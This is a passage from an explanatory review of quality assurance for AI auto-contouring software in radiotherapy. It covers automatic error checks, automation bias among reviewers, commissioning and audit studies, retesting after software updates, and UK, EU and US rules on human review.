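| All structures | 96.9% | 9% |

Overall accuracy was 93.9%, but the bad slices were artificial. The researchers made them by enlarging, shrinking, shifting or roughening approved contours by up to about 6 mm. Real models make other errors too, such as leaving out slices at the top of an organ, which a checker that processes one existing slice at a time may miss. The scans also came from initial planning, not from daily treatment sessions.

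The network gives an uncertainty estimate for each slice it classifies, and staff can review the uncertain ones. For the prostate, the researchers chose a threshold strict enough to catch every bad slice in the validation set. On the test set, this sent 33.9% of slices to a clinician, and the network correctly identified all the bad slices among the rest. Yan and colleagues describe the other 66.1% as suitable for automatic acceptance. But half of the test slices were bad, so some of that 66.1% must be slices that the network classified as bad with low uncertainty, and those need editing too.

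### Why most flagged masks are good

Bad masks are usually much rarer in a clinic than in a test set where half the masks are bad. Suppose 20 of a department's 1,000 masks are bad, and its automatic check flags 90% of the bad masks (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the good ones (its specificity).

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
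| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16% of the flagged masks are bad because errors are rare, which is also why most voxels highlighted on an uncertainty map may be right. The prostate checker would have the same problem when bad slices are rare. In its test, 91% of the flagged slices were bad, but that figure would fall to about 18% if only 2% of all slices were bad and its error rates stayed the same.

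A second check can reduce either the missed masks or the false alarms, but not both. In the next table, we assume that two checks each have 90% sensitivity and specificity and make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for flagging a mask | Masks flagged | Bad masks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 116 | 2 |
| Either of two checks flags it | 206 | 0.2 |
| Both checks flag it | 26 | 3.8 |

Real checks often fail on the same unusual patients, so the second row is optimistic about missed masks.

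Bad masks that the check misses are hard to find by sampling. If staff inspected 100 of the 884 unflagged masks at random, they would have only a 21% chance of seeing at least one of the two bad ones. They could estimate the check's miss rate much sooner by adding masks with known errors and counting how many it fails to flag.

### What flags do to attention

A reviewer who opens all 884 unflagged masks is looking for only two bad ones, and people tend to overlook rare things. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer was present in about 1% of the mammograms that radiologists read in that period, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, they missed 12%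 of the cancers. The later reading was also a laboratory exercise, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

About five good masks are flagged for every bad one. Some reviewers may start to dismiss flags, while others may assume that a flagged mask must be wrong and change a good one. None of these tests of contour checks measured either effect.

A department that reviews only the flagged masks will miss two errors, but its reviewers can give more attention to the other 18. If reviewers who inspect all 1,000 masks find 70% of the 20 errors, they find 14 and miss six. Reviewers who inspect only the flagged masks would have to find 14 of 18, or 78%, to do as well. About four errors would remain if they found 88%, as the radiologists did in the second reading, but more than seven would remain if they found only 70%.

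Full human review can miss errors and flag correct work. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), five medical physicists checked 20 automatic prostate plans, four of which had the wrong planning margin. Two never commented on margins and so missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged between 37% and 87% of the correct plans. Margins are harder to see than many contour errors, so these rates do not apply to masks.

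How software displays the result of a check also matters. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), volunteers without medical training searched mammograms for cancers with the help of computer messages that missed a third of them. The volunteers relied on the messages too much, but they missed fewer cancers when a definite message appeared only on suspicious images. This is a reason to mark only flagged masks and not show a green light on the rest, although the clinicians Huet-Dastarac and colleagues interviewed liked green lights.

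Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers, without raising more false alarms, when they searched each image before seeing the computer's marks. Reviewers could likewise see the results of a contour check only after finishing their own review. This would save no review time, but they would have less reason to rely on the check while searching.

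### The Delft slice-ranking study

Software can rank the slices within one organ so that the reviewer starts with the most important. In *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024) tested this with a radiation oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist from a Dutch proton therapy centre. Each had five minutes to mark which slices of head and neck organs needed editing, first in their usual way and then with a ranked list. They could choose how much weight the ranking gave to the model's uncertainty, its likely errors and the dose.

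The oncologist and the technologist both normally scrolled through neighbouring slices in order, which helped them keep track of the organ's three-dimensional shape. Both found the ranked list's jumps tiring and disorienting. The oncologist said that "jumping between slices is not logical" and went through one salivary gland from the lowest priority to the highest. The technologist kept drifting back to reviewing slice by slice. Both trusted dose more than the other two measures. The test had only two users and a short introduction, so it cannot show whether people would get used to the list.

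The researchers then simulated the review of six organs in 42 patients. In the error ranking, the simulated clinician opened only slices with errors. In the dose ranking, they opened only slices where the maximum dose exceeded the organ's limit.

| | Slices opened | Errors covered | Time (seconds) | Time with 4 extra seconds per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 140 | 100% | 1,036 | – |
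| Perfect error ranking | 98 | 100% | 855 | 1,233 |
| Dose ranking | 96 | 68% | 659 | 1,031 |

The extra four seconds allow for getting oriented after a jump. The researchers chose this figure and did not measure it, but whether ranking saves time depends on it. Error ranking stops saving time once each jump adds a little under two seconds, and dose ranking once each jump adds about four. The researchers suggest presenting short runs of neighbouring slices, which might reduce the added time.

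The simulated clinician opened almost the same number of slices under both rankings, so inspection time explains little of the 196-second difference. Most of the difference comes from the 32% of errors that dose ranking skipped, which the clinician never edited. This counts as a time saving only if those errors don't matter. In the brainstem, dose ranking covered only 20% of the errors, because most slices received less than the 54 Gy limit.

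Several other assumptions affect the comparison:

- The error ranking used the true differences from the hospital's contours. A real detector would miss some errors and open some good slices, so 855 seconds is a best case.
- The simulated clinician corrected every error on every slice they opened. Real reviewers do not, so all three methods look more thorough than they would be. Full review may gain the most from this, because its reviewer has to stay alert through many good slices.
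- The software already knew each organ's top and bottom. In practice, someone would have to check these first, which would take time and use up part of the saving.
- Editing took one second per ten pixels with a brush. Faster tools would shrink the advantage of dose ranking, about half of which comes from skipped edits.

No larger test of slice ranking with clinicians seems to have followed. The teams at the Mayo Clinic, in Bern and in Texas all tested their checks on stored contours, so their results do not show how much time reviewers would save or how many errors they would correct.

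### Checking some structures lightly

A department can also decide in advance which structures need less attention. Temple and Rowbottom (2024) argue for this in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, using data from 500 head and neck patients. They compared AI contours of four organs with manual ones and counted a gross failure when Dice was more than three standard deviations below its expected average. They excluded cases where the manual contour was at fault.

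| | Gross failures in 500 patients | Dice below which a contour failed |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | 2 (0.4%) | 0.63 |
| Jawbone | 11 (2.2%) | 0.85 |
| Left parotid | 7 (1.4%) | 0.58 |
| Right parotid | 4 (0.8%) | 0.51 |

In total, 24 of 2,000 contours (1.2%) failed. Temple and Rowbottom argue that people are likely to miss such rare errors even if they inspect everything, and that departments should match the depth of checking to the risk. *BAT-RM* offers some support from the pelvis, where the femoral heads, small bowel and body outline together accounted for less than 5% of reviewers' edits. But edit counts exclude any errors the reviewers missed.

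The main objection is that a contour can be harmful without being a gross failure. A right parotid contour with a Dice of 0.52 passes under this definition. In the Leeds brain tumour study, all the brainstem contours from the MRI models that had clinically significant dose errors would also have passed. Temple and Rowbottom acknowledge that they did not study subtler errors, which may still matter clinically.

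Low average failure rates also obscure higher rates among unusual patients. If each failure occurred in a different person, nearly 5% of the 500 patients had a failure, although the study covered only four organs. The researchers traced 15 failures to unusual anatomy, four to dental artefacts and three to the patient's position. In one case, the model marked a surgical plate as part of the jawbone. Tozuka and colleagues, who deliberately included patients with pacemakers, artificial hips or a collapsed lung, found much higher failure rates for some organs.

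Since 22 of the 24 failures had a visible cause, departments could give a full review to any patient with an implant, previous surgery, strong artefacts or an unusual position. But the researchers looked for causes only after a contour had failed and did not report how many patients with these features had good contours, so it is unclear how many extra reviews this rule would require.

Even a light check should include a view of the mask from the front or side. One parotid contour stopped where dental artefacts began, and a slice-by-slice distance measure missed the failure because it compared only slices that had both contours. A reviewer looking from the side could see within seconds that the contour left out the lower part of the gland.

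Target volumes and organs close to their dose limits deserve a full review, whether or not an automatic check has flagged them.

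## Commissioning a tool and monitoring how staff rely on it

A department has to know how the software performs on its own patients before it can decide which structures to check lightly. It learns this by testing the software before clinical use, which radiotherapy staff call commissioning. Once the software is in use, the department also needs to know whether staff still correct its errors.

### Professional guidance

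The Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 guidance is specific to contouring software and covers everything from choosing a product to retesting it each year. *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024) comes from the European radiotherapy society and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. It covers AI throughout radiotherapy, including planning treatment and predicting outcomes, and also advises model developers. Its expert group agreed on 19 statements and graded each as "recommended" or "highly recommended".

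Both documents cover software upgrades and testing before use. The College's is more practical for a department that has just bought a contouring tool, because it specifies how many cases to test, what to record and how often to retest.

*Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026) is a journal article that sets out the College's recommendations for the same stages. A task force of the American Society for Radiation Oncology is developing its own recommendations on commissioning and monitoring (ASTROnews, 2026). Hospitals still follow different procedures. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and states that the field has no agreed standard.

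### Testing on local cases

The College asks for at least 20 local cases per clinical protocol, none of them used to develop the model. The cases should include unusual patients, such as people with metal implants, previous surgery or a very high or low body weight. The reference can be an expert consensus or clinical contours that at least two independent clinicians have checked. Staff should compare overlap, distance, volume and dose, and also look at every contour.

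Twenty cases are enough to reveal a problem that affects most patients, but not a rare one.

| Share of patients with a failure | Chance of at least one failure in 20 cases |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |

Even if all 20 contours are good, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at the 95% confidence level). Including unusual patients makes failures more likely to appear, but the test then overstates how often they occur in ordinary practice.

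The software that measures segmentation accuracy also needs testing. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* warns that hospitals' own code for this typically contains bugs, with results differing by up to 200% between institutions. A department can check its code on simple shapes, such as two spheres, where it can work out the right answer.

A hospital can also reject a model during commissioning. MD Anderson did not approve the breast model, whose contours had an average Dice of only 0.66 with the clinical ones. In one patient, the software marked a shoulder as the breast. The hospital did approve the abdominal model after testing it on 20 patients. Dice averaged at least 0.95 for the kidneys, liver and spleen, and 0.89 for the stomach.

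### Writing down what to check and what to leave

The test results determine what the College calls the scope of use, a document that lists the structures, scan types, treatments and patient groups for which staff may use the software, along with any exclusions. For example, a department might exclude patients with artificial hips if the model performed badly on them.

The document should also define each structure, because one name can mean different things. British centres contour the heart alone for some treatments, but include the pulmonary artery for high-precision lung treatment. MD Anderson's clinical contours labelled "spinal cord" actually show the spinal canal. Comparing them with the model's contours of the cord itself made the new version of the software appear less accurate than the previous one.

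For daily review, the College advises checking target volumes and nearby organs first, and viewing each structure from the front and side as well as slice by slice. A checklist for each part of the body can include the model's known errors. Based on problems reported in London and Houston, some entries might look like this:

| Structure | What the department has learned | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
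| Oesophagus | The model sometimes leaves out one end | Check the top and bottom from the side in every patient |
| Prostate and rectum | The model performs worse when the patient has a gel spacer | Review every slice in these patients |
| Spinal canal | The model contours more of it than the plan needs | Leave the extra length if it lies far from the target |

Rules about what to leave unedited also matter. The College warns that staff can lose the time AI saves them if they edit its contours just to make them look more like human ones.

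### Training reviewers

Reviewing a contour is a different skill from drawing one, and the College expects staff to be trained in both. It suggests keeping a local collection of the model's failures for new reviewers to study. Staff also need to keep contouring some cases by hand, so they can still treat unusual patients or keep working if the software fails.

Loss of skill was also a major concern in *Multicentre prospective risk analysis* (2025), which examined a fully automated workflow for contouring and planning. The study rated the technical steps as low risk but raised more concern about how people interact with the software, especially whether they could judge its output in patients for whom it works poorly.

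Departments can also use hand-drawn practice cases as independent references for an audit if the clinician finishes each contour before seeing the AI version.

### Logging both contours

To monitor editing, a department needs the model's original contour as well as the approved one. The College recommends archiving the original files, which usually record the software version. The version record can disappear when files move between systems.

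A useful log would also record the reviewer, the treatment, the editing time and the reason for any large edit. Some hospitals have automated much of this work. In *Large Scale Breast Subset Analysis of Practice Patterns*, Dubrowski, Prashad and colleagues describe software that evaluates a commercial contouring tool in real time across Stanford University's network of sites.

### The Imperial audit

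*Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 months of monitoring at Imperial College Healthcare in London, where about 40 staff edited contours from a commercial product. Every two months, a script compared the model's contours with the approved ones for each organ that had a dose limit, using surface Dice with a 3 mm tolerance. The audit covered 1,255 patients.

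| | First two months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Surface Dice, all organs | 0.87 | 0.97 by the end |
| Contours left unedited, all organs | 21.5% | 40% by the end |
| Surface Dice, without three organs affected by changes | Stable | Stable |
| Contours left unedited, without those three organs | 24.5% | 40% to 47% |

Staff appear to have edited much less over time, but the hospital made three changes during the audit:

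- After two months, it began to include the neck of the femur in its femoral head contours, as the model already did.
- After about four months, it set the software to enlarge the spinal cord contour by 1 mm.
- After about six months, the vendor corrected a model that had been cutting off the top of a combined contour of the heart and pulmonary artery.

The femoral heads alone made up a fifth of the contours in the audit. Outside the three affected organs, average surface Dice hardly changed over time, so the new protocol and software settings explain practically all of the overall rise, but not why staff left more of the other organs' contours untouched.

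The 3 mm tolerance can explain why one measure rose and the other did not. A change smaller than the tolerance counts as an edit but does not lower surface Dice. For example, staff changed 69% of chest wall contours, yet the average surface Dice for the chest wall was 1.00. Most of the edits that staff no longer made were therefore probably small.

The mix of patients also changed. From the fourth two-month period, the hospital used different software for simple prostate cases, so the audit included fewer bladders and rectums. Staff edited 85% of bladders and 90% of rectums, so fewer of them would raise the share of unedited contours even if nobody's habits changed. But most of the increase came right after the first two months, before the software changed.

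Staff said they had adopted more standard contours and stopped making edits that could not affect the plan. The researchers thought this was probably both a conscious decision and automation bias, but could not tell how much each contributed. They did not analyse individual users or calculate the effect on dose. Editing of the main airways near the lungs also fell, which could reflect automation bias, but the audit included only 27 of these contours.

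The audit was more useful for finding unusual cases. It showed that the software sometimes contoured only the lower part of the oesophagus, including in five of 11 patients in one two-month period. The hospital reported this to the vendor. The audit also found a poor brainstem contour caused by using the wrong tool, and some airway and heart contours that staff had edited incorrectly. In all the unusual cases the researchers examined, staff had already corrected the contour or the problem had no clinical effect.

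However, this kind of audit gives an overlooked error the same perfect score as a contour that needed no edits.

### Differences between users

A department-wide average can hide differences between staff. In the Cyprus pilot, Doolan and colleagues monitored four radiographers' edits to the AI's contours for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. For 13 of 14 structures, the final contours were closer to the AI's than they had been at commissioning. For the brain, one radiographer edited about as much as at commissioning, and the other three edited less.

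The commissioning figures came from the team's earlier test of five products, in which an oncologist did the contouring, so some of the difference may reflect who did the editing rather than a change over time.

The poster describes the sharp rise in one radiographer's editing after this feedback as a reduction in automation bias, but the researchers had no independent reference to confirm that.

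The pilot is also less well documented than the Imperial audit. It appears as a conference poster on the website of PTW, a dosimetry company, and no full article seems to have followed. Two of the poster's six authors work for Inpictura, a private company.

In an audit of head and neck contours, Nealon and colleagues also found that one dosimetrist edited differently from the others and that editing declined over time. They attributed some of the unusual patterns to automation bias. The Imperial researchers saw little change after the first two months and suggest that their software may have needed only minor edits.

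### The Los Angeles pelvic MRI study

An older study compared the approved contours with an independent reference, which the audits above did not have. *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring* (Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues, 2023) examined an AI model for pelvic MRI in Los Angeles. Three expert planners contoured 20 patients from scratch, without seeing the contours used for treatment. Ten of the patients had been treated before the hospital introduced the model and ten afterwards.

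| Dice | Model and reference contours, 20 past cases | Model and final contours, first 30 cases with AI | Final contours and blinded experts, before AI | Final contours and blinded experts, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right femoral head | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Left femoral head | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Rectum | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

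Once planners started from the AI contours, their final contours agreed closely with the model's for all four organs. The femoral head contours moved closer to the experts' and became more consistent, but the rectum contours moved slightly away from the experts', though not significantly. Greater agreement with the model can therefore accompany either better or worse contours, even among the same staff.

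The study was too small to show whether the rectum contours really became less accurate. Given how much the scores varied, it would have needed about 20 patients from each period for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.03.

The effect on treatment seems to have been small. An experienced planner reviewed the final contours of the first 30 patients and found four slices, in two patients, with a low chance of meaningfully affecting the dose. The average differences in maximum dose to the bladder and rectum did not change significantly after the hospital introduced AI. Abdulkadir and colleagues conclude that automation bias occurred but did little harm.

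### Does rising agreement mean automation bias?

Chupetlovska and colleagues warn that if the Dice between the same model's masks and the final masks rises over time while editing time falls, automation bias may be the cause.

An example shows why this is only a warning. Suppose each mask contains 1,000 voxels and reviewers add as many voxels as they remove, without introducing new errors.

| | Model's errors | Errors corrected | Errors left | Dice, model and final mask | Dice, final mask and reference |
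|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Reviewers overlook more errors | 200 | 60 | 140 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Reviewers knowingly leave harmless errors | 200 | 60 | 140 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| The model improves | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In all three later situations, reviewers edit half as much as at the start and agreement with the model rises to 0.97. The department can use an independent reference to check whether accuracy has improved. To tell overlooked errors from harmless ones that reviewers chose to leave, it would also need to calculate dose or ask reviewers what they saw.

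Editing time can also fall because staff become faster with the tools or because the department treats more patients with simple anatomy. At Imperial, staff edited the brachial plexus less after the hospital began to contour it for breast and lung treatments with looser limits.

A problem can also occur without the warning sign. For example, if a new scanner increases the model's errors from 200 to 300 and reviewers still correct only 120, agreement between the model and the final mask stays at 0.94, but uncorrected errors rise from 80 to 180. Bias that was already present when monitoring began would not produce a trend either.

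### Finding the cause

Three further checks can help separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Seeded errors | Blinded manual contours | Results for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved | Reviewers find as many as before | The model's unedited masks are closer to the manual ones | Everyone edits less after the update |
| The protocol now matches the model | Reviewers find as many as before | The model is closer where the protocol changed | Everyone edits less after the change |
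| Reviewers tolerate harmless errors | Reviewers correct those that affect the plan and leave the rest | The remaining errors do not affect the plan | Reviewers can say what they are leaving and why |
| Automation bias | Reviewers miss more, including errors that affect the plan | Some of the remaining errors affect the plan | Some reviewers may change more than others |

A department can report results for each user with little extra work if the log records who edited each contour. It should compare staff who treat similar patients, because a person who handles the most difficult cases will edit more.

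Deliberately adding errors to masks is the most direct way to test whether reviewers find mistakes. The test is especially useful when a reviewer starts editing less without an obvious reason, and the department can repeat it to see whether training has helped. It is worthwhile because clinicians in the OSAIRIS exercise left errors in place.

Blinded manual contours take the most time, so a department would normally draw them only for a random sample of cases. The sample should include contours that staff accepted without changes, because overlooked errors would otherwise stay hidden there. Running the model on cases that staff contoured before it was introduced, as Wang and colleagues did in Beijing, also helps separate the model's accuracy from its influence on staff.

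If these checks point to automation bias, the Imperial researchers suggest showing staff examples from the audit or occasionally asking them to contour by hand. The department should then repeat the seeded-error test, since more editing could just mean that staff have started changing good contours.

### Retesting after updates and other changes

The College recommends retesting the software on a fixed set of local cases at least once a year and whenever the imaging system changes. A new scanner setting can affect the contours even if the model stays the same. The Imperial researchers cite an earlier audit of more than 700 breast and lung patients, in which a different CT protocol changed how much staff had to edit the contours.

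Retrained models need testing before clinical use. Changes to the hardware or supporting software can also alter a model's output. Reviewers may miss a gradual change because they get used to an error as it becomes more common.

Barati and colleagues retested MD Anderson's contouring software after a major upgrade in June 2025. They compared both versions on the scans of the 75 patients originally used for commissioning. Most results were similar or slightly better. For example, average Dice for the jawbone rose from 0.87 to 0.89. However, left lung contours became slightly less accurate.

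The vendor had updated eight models, none of them for the jawbone or lungs. Departments should therefore retest every structure they use, not just those on the vendor's list.

In the most serious failure, the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall in one of the 18 chest patients. Barati and colleagues recommend reporting such failures separately, because good averages can hide them. Average dose differences can be misleading too. For the oesophagus, the median difference in mean dose was about 1% of the prescribed dose, but the average was 12%. In a few patients the difference reached about 46%, often because the software had cut off part of the organ.

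Retesting a new version takes less work if staff first look for structures that it contours differently. Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, compared three versions of a commercial product on 28 organs in 109 people in Tokyo. They used oncologists' contours as a reference only for the organs whose contours differed significantly between versions. This method will not reveal an error that all the versions share.

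In diagnostic radiology, a software update can make a stable lesion appear to grow or shrink. *EASE*, a system that measures slow-growing brain tumours, reprocesses 20 reference scans after every update to check for this. The hospital can use the new version if the masks have not changed; otherwise, an experienced neuroradiologist rates them again.

The EASE team treats a volume difference of more than 25% in any accepted mask as substantial. For a spherical lesion 20 mm across, a 25% increase in volume adds only about 1.5 mm to the diameter. But 25% may still be too high a threshold for a slow-growing tumour. If the tool is updated between a patient's two scans, it is safer to run the new version on both before comparing the volumes.

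### What the law requires of human review

In the UK, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 set out the duties of staff involved in radiotherapy. The College says that contouring software does not change these duties. Each department's procedures must state who may approve contours, and the department must keep a fully manual contouring route available.

NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS in England, also requires a trained professional to review every AI contour, and edit it where needed, before anyone uses it for planning. In 2023, NICE approved nine products on this condition while researchers gathered more evidence. Open-source and in-house tools must also meet medical device rules before clinical use.

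Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is generally the case for contouring software. Article 14 does not yet apply to these devices. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.

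A product's intended-use statement describes the uses for which its manufacturer has obtained approval. The US Food and Drug Administration's clearance for AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, the product tested in Tokyo, requires departments to use it with software for reviewing, editing and accepting the contours. The clearance allows only trained medical professionals to use the output, and it excludes automatic detection or contouring of lesions.

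These rules require a competent person to be able to reject or change a mask, but they do not set a minimum review time or specify what share of errors a reviewer must find. Each department has to set those standards itself.
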